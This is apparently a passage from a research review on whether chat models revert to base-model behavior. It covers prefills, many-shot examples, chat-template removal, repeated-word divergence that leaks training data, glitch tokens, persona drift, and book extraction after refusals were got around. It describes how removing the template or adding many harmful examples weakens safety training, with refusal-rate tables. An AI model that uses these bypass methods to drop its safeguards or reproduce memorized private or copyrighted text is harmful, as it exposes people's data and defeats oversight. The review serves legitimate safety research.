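How far the behavior spreads is evidence of what the model has inferred from the examples. Anil and colleagues found that examples of discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, but examples from many harmful categories did. In the newer Gemini model, eight pieces of bad financial advice were enough to affect answers about philosophy and creative writing. On questions unrelated to money, danger or the law, 28.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% when the advice came as documents. This looks more like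 a change in the assistant's character, which the selection reading predicts, than like copying a narrow pattern.

As with prefill, a better test of reversion would compare paired models on behavior the prompt doesn't specify, such as how they format replies, whether they stop at the end of a turn, and whether they invent the user's next question.

### Turning a base model into an assistant

Examples can also move a base model toward assistant behavior. URIAL, a method Lin and colleagues used to build assistants without training, puts the same system prompt and three examples before every question. They wrote the sample answers to resemble those of a polished chatbot. Each one affirms the question, gives background, works through a detailed list, and ends with a friendly summary that includes any safety warnings. When the sample answers were plainer, people often liked the model's replies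 less, even when the replies contained no factual errors.

The number of examples that can make a base model act like an assistant (three) isn't comparable to the number it took to overcome an assistant's training (as many as 256). If assistant-style text started at odds of one in a thousand, each of the three examples would need to supply only about 2.3 nats of evidence to bring it to even odds, which is very little for an answer hundreds of tokens long. The system prompt supplies more evidence. URIAL also elicits a common kind of text, whereas the many-shot prompts have to overcome training specifically against the behavior they show.

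URIAL shows that a prompt was enough to make these base models write like assistants. But the post-trained models it matched date from 2023, so the result doesn't show that three examples could replace the much heavier post-training that developers use now.

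## Observations of chat models given documents instead of conversations

Prefilled replies and long runs of examples keep the input in the form of a conversation. A researcher can also remove that form by leaving out the chat template or by writing input that looks like part of a file. Post-training data consists almost entirely of conversations, so these inputs test the model on a kind of text that post-training barely covered.

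### A poem request and a placeholder

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. The model closed a quotation mark and several brackets instead of writing a poem, then continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that combines code with text. The metadata listed the programming language as Python 3.12.7 and ended with the file format version.

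Without the chat template, nothing marks the request as a message to an assistant. The same sentence could come from a forum post, a list of sample prompts or a programming exercise. Marks and colleagues think the model treated the request as a field in a notebook's metadata and produced a plausible continuation.

Reversion is the most likely explanation. The model wasn't imitating a notebook on request, since nobody had asked for one, and the text was too well-formed to be a breakdown. But the example meets only the weakest test for reversion, which is resemblance to web text. A word-for-word match with pretraining data would add little evidence, because notebook metadata varies little between files. The base model's probabilities for the text would be more informative, but Marks and colleagues don't report them.

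The other case happened in a conversation, where a user message to Claude Opus 4.5 contained only "{prompt}". The model replied with the rest of a Python script, which sent a request to one of Anthropic's models, returned the result, started checking for new tasks and continued for many more lines.

In Python, curly braces can mark where a program will insert text. A script that calls Claude might therefore contain a label for the human's turn, then "{prompt}", then a label for the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues point out that Anthropic's standard conversation format uses the same labels. If the model's whole input is this text, it could be either a real conversation or a few lines of source code.

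Suppose the labels alone favor a real conversation over source code by 10,000 to 1. If one user message in a million is just "{prompt}", but one in ten scripts with these labels has that placeholder between them, then the placeholder favors source code by 100,000 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 1 in favor of source code.

The placeholder is stronger evidence than the poem that post-training leaves base-model behavior in place, because the model wrote it in the Assistant's reply, the part post-training covers most heavily. The ambiguity depends on labels that also occur in ordinary files. A template made of special tokens that almost never appear in pretraining data should be less ambiguous.

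### Open models without the template

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 completions from 16 open-weight, post-trained models in the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. Each completion started from one of 36 short openings that named no subject, such as "Actually," or "This article presents,".

With the chat template, the models often answered such openings by asking what the user wanted, but without it they wrote on subjects from cooking to archaeology. The subjects varied with the kind of opening, as expected if the models were inferring a kind of document. Openings typical of articles led to more text about medicine and biology, while math and programming were among the most common subjects after bare punctuation.

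Removing the template also made the output more varied. With the template, 14 models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also compared it to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

But much of the text doesn't look like a random sample of the web. Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and math another 24.6%. Of the programming text, 68.2% was at an advanced or expert level. One sample includes a guess that a problem comes from the USA Computing Olympiad, a discussion of an alternative algorithm and an implementation plan. This looks more like the reasoning that models produce in reinforcement learning than a web page.

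Traces of the Assistant also remained. In 6.8% of completions, the model got stuck repeating a phrase. Polite expressions such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of these repetitive completions from Qwen and 26.9% from GPT-OSS, but only 0.6% from DeepSeek. Some of this politeness could come from chatbot output in the pretraining data. Kwon and Zou didn't test the paired base models, so their results show that the template strongly affects what these models write, but not how closely their output without it resembles base-model text.

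Li and colleagues compared models trained with human feedback to their base models, using documents written by people. When the models trained with human feedback continued their own text, they gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On the human documents, this extra confidence largely disappeared, and the models were slightly less certain than their base models. The extra confidence therefore seems to occur mostly when a model continues its own writing. Although the models' uncertainty on the human documents was similar to that of their base models, their predictions still differed, and they predicted the documents worse.

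### Assistant traits in other text

Two observations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are evidence against complete reversion outside the Assistant's replies. In the first, Marks and colleagues had the model continue a user's unfinished message, in which a coin flip decides the task the user will give. The task is to calculate the probability that two dice add up to 7 if the coin lands heads, or to write a program to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result of the flip.

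In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice problem was among the model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program was among its least preferred. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

Marks and colleagues then built 50 versions from five preferred and five dispreferred tasks. Each pair appeared twice, with heads and tails swapped, so a general bias toward the word "heads" would cancel out. They compared only the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", rescaled to add up to 1. The post-trained model gave substantially more probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

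Rescaled to sum to 100%, the 88% and 1% become 98.9% and 1.1%. If the base model gave the two options equal probability on that input, the KL divergence is about 0.63 nats, and an observer would need about five samples on average to identify the post-trained model at odds of 20 to 1. That is a substantial difference for text outside the Assistant's replies.

This is the best controlled of Anthropic's observations, because it includes the paired base model and many versions of the input. It shows that post-training affects how the model continues a user's turn, but the input was laid out as a conversation, so the effect may not extend to a notebook or a forum page.

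The second observation did involve a plain document, headed as instructions for making a biological weapon. Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject immediately. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models in general strongly resist writing certain kinds of extremely harmful text, even outside the Assistant's turns. They don't report how the base model continued this document, so part of the resistance could come from what the developer left out of the pretraining data.

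### Three explanations

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for these exceptions. The whole network may hold values (the shoggoth view), the Assistant's traits may leak into other text (the operating system view), or the network may have learned to expect stories in which events generally go the way the Assistant would prefer.

Leakage explains the weapon document more easily than the coin flip. If every author the model simulates has some of the Assistant's caution, an author who has begun a set of weapon instructions might well drop the subject. But even if a user shared the Assistant's preferences and hoped for heads, a fair coin would land tails half the time, and an honest user would report that. A learned expectation about stories explains the coin flip better because it applies to events as well as characters.

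Values held by the whole network could explain both results, but also almost any other result the Assistant would like, so these two cases are weak evidence for such values. In the published coin flip, it's also unclear whether the model favored a task it preferred or avoided a harmful one. Testing pairs of harmless tasks would separate these possibilities. It would also be useful to give the task to a human character instead of the Assistant. If the bias disappeared, it would seem to depend on what the Assistant itself would have to do next.

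The evidence from Claude consists of a few cases that its developer chose. For the poem and the placeholder, Marks and colleagues show one completion each and don't say how often similar ones occurred. Anyone with access to the same model could repeat the placeholder experiment by sending "{prompt}" as an ordinary message. The other experiments require control over the raw input, and Barbero and colleagues note that closed models enforce the chat template. Outsiders also lack the base models needed for a comparison.

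### Refusals with and without the template

Controlled measurements of refusals exist for older models. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same 520 harmful requests, first in the ordinary chat template and then with all the template's tokens removed. They used a separate model to judge whether each reply was harmful, and also counted the replies that contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

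| Model | Harmful replies with template | Harmful replies without template | Replies with no refusal phrase, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.0% | 50.0% | 65.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.9% | 55.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The requests stayed the same, so the template alone made a large difference. Without it, at least half of Vicuna's replies contained no refusal phrase but weren't judged harmful either. Some of these may have continued the request as a document, but the study counted only harmful replies and refusals.

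Removing the template didn't return every model to base-model behavior. Without the template, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 12.7% of requests, whereas its base model gave them to 68.6% of requests in a separate study by Qi and colleagues. The studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the safety training still worked without the template.

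Jiang and colleagues also replaced each model's template with two other conversation formats. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful replies 50% of the time with no template, but at most 1.5% of the time in either of these formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate was 4.6% in one and 9.0% in the other, both lower than in its own template. For these models, refusals seem to depend more on some sign of a conversation than on the exact tokens used in training. The selection reading explains this more easily than a block tied to particular tokens would.

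Vicuna and GPT-3.5 behaved differently, giving harmful replies about as often in a foreign format as with no template (37.9% for Vicuna and 77.7% for GPT-3.5). No single explanation of the template's role fits all five models.

The template may matter partly because it puts a few fixed tokens between the user's request and the reply. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin et al., 2025) found that safety decisions in various post-trained models rely too heavily on information gathered at those tokens. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a model's internal activity represents harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, which is normally part of the template.

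Without the template, a model might therefore still represent a request as harmful but lack the token position where a refusal usually forms. A foreign format would put other tokens in that position, which may be why it was enough for some models to refuse. This explanation also fits the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues restored refusals far into a harmful reply by inserting the tokens that open an assistant turn.

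Training can reduce the dependence on the template. Jiang and colleagues found that further training against the weakness worked but significantly worsened the model's general performance. Leong and colleagues report promising results from detaching the safety mechanisms from the template's tokens.

Jiang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Sonnet 4.5's response to the weapon document suggests that safety training in newer models may extend further beyond conversations, but a single document can't replace a test with hundreds of requests.

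### The template with nothing in it

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran the opposite experiment in *Magpie*, giving Llama-3-Instruct only the template tokens that open a user's turn. The model wrote a question a user might ask. When the researchers then added the tokens that open the assistant's turn, the model answered its own question.

Xu and colleagues generated 4 million instructions with responses in this way. In the set from the 70-billion-parameter model, more than half of the instructions were requests for information, and many others were for creative writing, advice, plans or help with math. When they trained the Llama-3-8B base model on such conversations, it performed about as well as Meta's instruct version on some tasks. The conversations generated with the template evidently contained much of what an assistant needs to learn.

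Xu and colleagues suspected that the models retained some memory of the instructions used in post-training, but they couldn't check because Meta hadn't published that data. Barbero and colleagues tested for memorization in OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They generated 1,000 texts from the token that separates documents, and another 1,000 from that token followed by the opening of a user's turn. For each text, they found the post-training example closest in meaning, and they counted the text as memorized if the similarity score was above 0.95.

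The average similarity was 0.857 with the separator alone and 0.892 with the opening of the template. The template moved the output only modestly closer to the post-training data. The 0.857 is hard to interpret without knowing how ordinary web text would score, so it doesn't show that the model was already producing post-training data from the separator alone.

The same probe recovered data used in reinforcement learning. Given the start of its template, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a Qwen2.5 base model trained with reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The probability of some training questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising because the training method isn't designed to make the questions themselves more likely.

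A chat template works much like the opening lines of a familiar kind of document. Post-training also teaches a model what users tend to write, and can do so even when it doesn't directly reward predicting their messages. Xu and colleagues report that their method works on models whose training excluded user instructions from the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

This suggests a simpler explanation for the coin flip. Under 1% of the data from Llama-3-Instruct contained potentially harmful instructions or responses. If Claude's post-training conversations were similarly harmless, a user turn that leads to a dice problem would resemble them more than one that leads to a poisoning program. Claude could then favor heads because it had learned which conversations are typical, without preferring either task.

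## Repetition, rare tokens and the recovery of memorized text

Word-for-word pretraining text is the strongest sign of reversion because a program can check whether output copies a particular document. Deciding whether output looks like a notebook or a forum page takes judgment.

A long match is very unlikely to be an accident. If each token of a passage had a probability of 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose, a model would produce a given 50-token passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If memorization raised each probability to 0.99, the model would produce the whole passage in about 60% of attempts.

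### Verbatim text from ChatGPT

In July 2023, researchers noticed that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat a single word forever, it wrote the word several hundred times and then began writing unrelated text, a change they called divergence. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of this text came from the model's training data.

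Engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox had seen similar output in April 2023 but took it for hallucination (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024, *Bye Bye Bye*). A reader can't easily tell a real web page from an invented one, so recognizing the text as memorized depended on having a collection of documents to search.

OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues merged four public training datasets into a 9-terabyte substitute. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared verbatim in the merged data. To choose that length, they checked news articles written after the datasets were made. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

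This method misses many matches. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 samples of ChatGPT's output and found 150, but only 70 were in the collection.

With $200 worth of queries, they recovered over 10,000 different passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, puts the number at 27,171. The passages included paragraphs from novels, all of "The Raven", computer code, the abstract of a scientific paper and the contact details of real people. The longest was a website's terms of service, at over 4,000 characters.

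| Model and input | Share of output tokens in verbatim matches |
|---|---|
| Open base models, given fragments of Wikipedia | 0.03% to 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, given fragments of Wikipedia | 0.85% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), given fragments of Wikipedia | 0.02% |
| ChatGPT, asked to repeat a word | about 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, outputs that diverged | 0.35% |

The well-known finding that ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times as often comes from comparing the fourth row with the third. In this comparison, fragments of Wikipedia represent normal use, although few users would send them.

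The model in the second row is the closest public model to the GPT-3.5 base model, which was never made public. Nasr and colleagues sometimes call this model a base model, but OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, though not to hold conversations.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs. Only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were verbatim copies, and they came from 23 documents.

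These low shares don't count against reversion, since Gemini's 0.35% is well within the range of the open base models.

The verbatim passages meet the strongest test of reversion, but they make up a small share of the output and don't establish that the rest was reversion too. Nasr and colleagues describe much of the diverged text as nonsensical, and some of it may have been a breakdown instead.

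### Text the model had written and then could not complete

Nasr and colleagues next took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced and gave each one back to the model without its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly and came close on another 4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75% of the same passages exactly.

ChatGPT failed to complete more than 90% of the passages that it had already written out in full. Researchers who ran only the completion test might have concluded that post-training had erased the text, so failed attempts to recover text are weak evidence that it has been removed.

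The two models had probably received different post-training but had memorized the same passages, which suggests that the passages came from their shared pretraining. Nasr and colleagues think that fine-tuning erased so little of this text because pretraining lasts much longer.

### What the providers changed

The researchers told OpenAI about the problem on August 30, 2023, and published their findings 90 days later. Breitenbach and Wood report that by then OpenAI had begun to reject prompts containing long runs of a single token.

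The filter didn't cover every kind of repetition. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood made GPT-3.5 diverge into text that matched the manual of a programming tool, and GPT-4 into text that closely followed a passage in Genesis. OpenAI confirmed the problem and had widened the filter by January 29. It also added a time limit for very long requests.

Filtering prompts does not change a model's weights. If a service stops diverging after adding a filter, the model may still diverge on the same prompts without it.

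There is less evidence about newer models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still diverged once the researchers got past its safeguards, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating. The researchers didn't check the diverged text for training data.

Results from open chat models suggest that ChatGPT was unusual in reproducing training text when given repeated-word prompts. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, gave such prompts to Llama 2-Chat 70B, Llama 3-Instruct 70B and Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B, and found no verbatim training text in 500 replies from each. Nasr and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT may have memorized more because OpenAI trained it on the same documents many times.

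### Three explanations of divergence

The original explanation is that the post-trained behavior fails and ordinary next-token prediction continues. Nasr and colleagues connect this with how developers prepare pretraining text, joining many documents end to end with a special separator token between them. The text after a separator is unrelated to the text before it, so the model learns to disregard the earlier text. If a long repetition affects the network much as a separator does, the model will disregard the user's request and begin a new document.

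They found some support for this in LLaMA 7B, an open base model. As a token repeated, part of the model's activity in the last layer quickly came to resemble its activity at the token that marks the start of a text.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, offer a mechanism that could produce this resemblance. It involves attention, the part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In simplified form, an attention layer computes

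output = Σ a(j) × v(j), with Σ a(j) = 1,

where v(j) is the information at position j, a(j) is the weight it gets, and the sum covers the current position and all earlier ones.

The first token of a text has nothing before it, so its attention output is its own value vector, v. If the text is one token repeated a thousand times, every v(j) in the first layer is the same, because these models encode position in the attention weights and not in v. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights are, so the first layer gives the thousandth copy the same output as the first.

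A real prompt also contains other text, such as the chat template and the user's request, but this text has less influence as the number of repeats grows. If 20 other tokens each get five times the weight of a repeated token, they make up 67% of the average after 50 repeats, 9% after 1,000 and 1% after 10,000. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of repeats goes to infinity, the network's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of the same token by itself.

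Mistaking a token for the first one matters because later layers give the first token a very large share of their attention. They apparently use it as a harmless place to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In the models Yona and colleagues examined, one or two neurons in an early layer create the sink by greatly increasing the size of the first token's internal activity. A long repetition activates the same neurons at the repeated tokens, so later layers attend heavily to those tokens too, which disrupts the model's normal processing.

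The number of repeats needed to create a sink ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1-7B to 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some words never created one.

To test whether the neurons were responsible, the researchers held the relevant neuron's activity at its ordinary level. In the examples they show, the model then kept repeating as instructed. Its scores on five standard tests changed by less than 2 percentage points.

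This explains why the repetition breaks down, but Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear why training text sometimes follows. The one example they could compare with public training data came from the base model Pythia-12B, which wrote a few sentences about 3D printing. They call this passage a rephrasing of a web page in the model's training data, but the wording is quite different, so the passage may just reflect general knowledge.

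Ko and colleagues looked for a signal that comes just before memorized text. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v).

Researchers gave 500 repeated-word prompts to the base model Llama 2 70B, which diverged on 78% of them. In the example they show, entropy rose and stayed high for several tokens before the model began to recite "The Lord is my shepherd". Entropy also rose briefly in other outputs, but usually by less and for fewer tokens. The researchers consider sustained uncertainty necessary but not sufficient for this kind of recall.

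For repeated words, that conclusion rests on very few cases. In the main comparison of methods, Llama 2 70B produced verbatim text in only 0.2% of its replies to repeated-word prompts, or once in 500.

Ko and colleagues report averages for other kinds of input. When the prompt was random tokens, mean entropy was 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorized passage and 6.10 bits over the first five tokens of replies without one, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 100 and 69 tokens respectively. The gap was much larger (7.21 against 3.81 bits) for models that had received further training and were then prompted with a fragment of Wikipedia. Both comparisons mix the effect of memorization with that of position, because the tokens before a memorized passage can come from any point in a reply, while the others always come from the start.

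Experiments that deliberately raise a model's uncertainty provide better evidence. When Ko and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B inputs designed to keep it uncertain, 22.2% of its replies contained verbatim training text, about twice the rate for random tokens.

### Observations that separate the explanations

Base models also diverge. Nasr and colleagues observed this in all 12 open models they tested, none of which had been trained as chat assistants. A base model has no post-trained behavior to lose, so a failure of post-training can't be the general reason that models stop repeating. The attention explanation can also apply to base models because it involves only mechanisms that a model acquires in pretraining.

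The effect also depends on how many tokens the repeated word has. After GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had written a one-token word 250 times, the probability that it would write it again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. The attention explanation predicts a difference, because the average of two alternating tokens isn't the same as either token alone. If the instruction simply had less influence as the reply grew longer, the probability should have fallen for both kinds of word.

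Breitenbach and Wood later got divergence from two-token phrases, which complicates this evidence. Yona and colleagues found that different tokens can also create false first tokens in LLaMA-2 if the same part of the first attention layer handles both. That could explain the two-token results, but they didn't test OpenAI's models.

Neither explanation accounts for how much training text appears. LLaMA 65B diverged into memorized text in less than 0.14% of cases, far less often than ChatGPT. The amount a model has memorized must matter, and perhaps the first few words it produces after the repetition do too.

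The uncertainty that Ko and colleagues measured fits both accounts. The first words of a new document are hard to predict, so a model that has just lost its context should be uncertain for a few tokens, whatever the cause. If it then generates the opening of a well-known text, the rest is easy to predict and the uncertainty disappears.

The explanations therefore fit together as stages of one process. Repetition disturbs attention, the prompt loses its influence, and the model starts a different text, occasionally one it has memorized. Researchers infer the first stage in ChatGPT from smaller open models, because nobody outside OpenAI can examine ChatGPT's neurons.

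If divergence follows this sequence, the chat template loses its influence along with the rest of the earlier text, so a diverged chat model should write much as the same model does without the template. In that condition, the models Kwon and Zou tested still showed traces of the Assistant. If diverged output had the same traces, the model would have lost its cues without fully returning to its base distribution. None of the three studies compared diverged output with output produced without the template.

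### Rare tokens

A single strange token can also make a chat model behave oddly. These cases became widely known through "SolidGoldMagikarp", a February 2023 online report by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, named after one of the tokens. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), the report popularized the simple test of asking the model to repeat the token. Models can easily repeat normal tokens but often fail with what are now called glitch tokens.

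*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains where such tokens come from. Before training a model, developers build its vocabulary with a separate program, which repeatedly merges neighboring pieces of text into longer tokens. They often run this program on a different, smaller dataset than the one they train the model on. A string that is common in the vocabulary dataset can get its own token but hardly occur in the training data, so the model has little or no chance to learn what the token means.

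When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may hallucinate or produce garbled text. Later work has mostly developed faster ways to find these tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a method that detects them by the significant deviations they cause in a model's attention patterns and middle-layer activity. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) instead searches for tokens that leave a model with low confidence in its next prediction, which works without access to the model's internals.

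Most of this behavior looks like malfunction rather than reversion. A post-trained model normally has the same vocabulary as its base model, so if a token barely appeared in the pretraining data, neither model has learned a meaning for it. The base model therefore has no better way of handling the token that post-training could have hidden. If both models produced the same garbled reply, they would count as close on the probability test, but only because they share a defect.

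Chat template tokens are an exception. They gain meaning only during post-training, so they can make the base model malfunction while the chat model behaves normally.

Under-trained tokens could still cause reversion indirectly. Land and Bartolo note that these tokens might help a user get around a model's safeguards by taking the model outside the range of its training. If an under-trained token weakened the signs that the prompt is a conversation without making the rest unreadable, the model might continue the prompt as a document. To show this, researchers would need fluent output to which the paired base model also assigns high probability, not just a failure to repeat the token.

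### Books continued on request

The most extensive recent recoveries of training text come from tests in which researchers asked models for it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They supplied text from the beginning of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked the model to continue it exactly. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book.

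They measured the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in nearly exact passages of at least 100 matching words. This minimum keeps stock phrases and short quotations from raising the score. The results for the first Harry Potter book were as follows.

| Model | Followed a plain request to continue | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8% |
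| Grok 3 | Yes | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.0% |

Claude and GPT-4.1 continued the book only after the researchers got around their refusals, and GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter. Each figure comes from one run, and the settings differed between models, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models. A low figure may result from a firm refusal, an output filter or weak memorization of the book.

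The researchers tried to recover thirteen books, chosen mostly because a Llama base model was already known to have memorized them. Most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright.

These results show that hundreds of pages of memorized text can survive post-training almost intact. They are not evidence of reversion in the way the ChatGPT passages are, because the researchers asked for the text. Gemini was only following an instruction when it continued Harry Potter. Claude's case is closer to reversion, since its developer had trained it to refuse, but a model can stop refusing and still act as an assistant.

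Further training can also bring out memorized text, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recovered over 80% of some books in this way.

### Stored knowledge and stored dispositions

Post-training didn't remove the recovered passages, because a model can't recite thousands of words that its weights no longer hold, but other memorized text may have been lost. Nasr and colleagues gave fragments of Wikipedia to Llama 2 70B and its chat version. Verbatim matches made up 4.11% of the base model's tokens and 0.0% of the chat model's. Further training meant to turn the chat model back into a text predictor raised its share to only 1.44%. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the rest may still be there but harder to reach, though the chat model could also have forgotten some of it.

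The chat template doesn't account for the whole difference between Llama 2-Chat 70B and its base model, because post-training made recitation much rarer even without the template. When Ko and colleagues ran their uncertainty-raising inputs on the chat model without it, 1.2% of the replies contained verbatim text, compared with 22.2% for the base model.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as continuing a stranger's sentence instead of answering it, or helping with a harmful request. A helpful assistant, a forum poster and a villain could all recite the same psalm, so knowing a text by heart implies very little about dispositions.

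The ChatGPT passages are somewhat more informative about reversion than the books because nobody had asked for them. The model was writing out a document rather than responding to the user, which is what a base model does and an assistant ordinarily doesn't. But the experiment shows this for only one unusual kind of input, and it doesn't show whether the model would also have expressed opinions, treated people or handled dangerous subjects as its base model would.

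Memorized text may also be unusually likely to survive post-training, because post-training seldom overturns a confident prediction. Once a memorized passage is under way, the model is nearly certain of each next token. Dispositions show up more in choices with several plausible continuations, such as whether to answer or refuse, where post-training has the most effect. A model could therefore keep whole books memorized while losing many of its base model's habits.

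The diverged text that matched nothing would be better evidence about those habits. Researchers could compare its subjects, tone and treatment of sensitive topics with those of text that the paired base model produces after the same repetition. Only OpenAI could have done this for ChatGPT, but anyone can try it with open models that have public base versions.

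## Measurements of drift over long conversations

A model's behavior can shift gradually during an ordinary conversation, even when no one has added a prefill or a prompt full of examples to change it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chat model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French or to respond with joy. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the new answer with a short program. This kept the test questions out of the conversation itself.

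Over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B Chat followed its own instructions less and less, and gradually began to follow its partner's.

The researchers attribute the drift to attention decay, in which the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. If the prompt has m tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over a text of t tokens, the prompt's share is m/t, which shrinks as t grows. But in the part of LLaMA2-7B that they plotted, the share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The other speaker's messages apparently affect the share more than the number of tokens does. These measurements show that attention decay and drift occur together, but not that one causes the other.

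No longer following an assigned instruction is different from reverting to base-model behavior. A model that was told to write in French and stops may just have gone back to being an English-speaking assistant. To find out whether the Assistant persona itself fades, researchers need to measure how Assistant-like the model's replies are.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built such a measure for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, reviewer, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They then used another model to discard responses in which the tested model didn't play the role.

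The researchers then recorded each model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. They averaged these over each role's responses to get a vector for that role. They also made a vector for the default Assistant from responses to the same questions, with either no system prompt or an instruction to behave normally.

Principal component analysis then gave the directions along which the vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and consultants. The roles fell in nearly the same order in each model, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

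Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

v = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the role vectors).

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto v. To check that the axis affects behavior, the researchers added multiples of v to the activations while the models wrote. Pushing the models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities. For example, when told to act as a debugger, Qwen ordinarily introduced itself as Qwen, but after the push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

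Much of this axis already exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's responses through its base model, the main directions were nearly identical to those in the post-trained model. They also added the axis to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions then described more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer spiritual purposes. They conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. These results are good evidence for the selection reading.

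The axis is also a limited measure of reversion because the researchers built it by comparing the Assistant with other characters, without using any base-model text. A low position means a reply is less like the Assistant's, but not necessarily closer to what the base model would write. For example, a ghost story and a page of notebook metadata might well have the same position on the axis.

### Which conversations cause drift

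Lu and colleagues next had each model talk with a user simulated by Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. In coding and writing help, the models drifted only slightly and stayed in the Assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical talk about AI. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

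Conversations of the same length had very different effects, so length alone can't be the cause. In a second, more direct analysis, the researchers turned about 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in its change from the previous reply.

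The gap between these figures is about what one would expect if each reply depended only on the latest message. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5 because conversations stay on a subject. The latest message would then explain only about 12% of the variance in the change, because the change depends equally on the previous message. These results would be harder to explain if drift, once started, continued on its own.

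Even so, the conversation's history may matter indirectly because, as Lu and colleagues note, each user message depends on the context. A user's tenth message responds to nine earlier replies, so a model that encourages intense talk will receive more of it.

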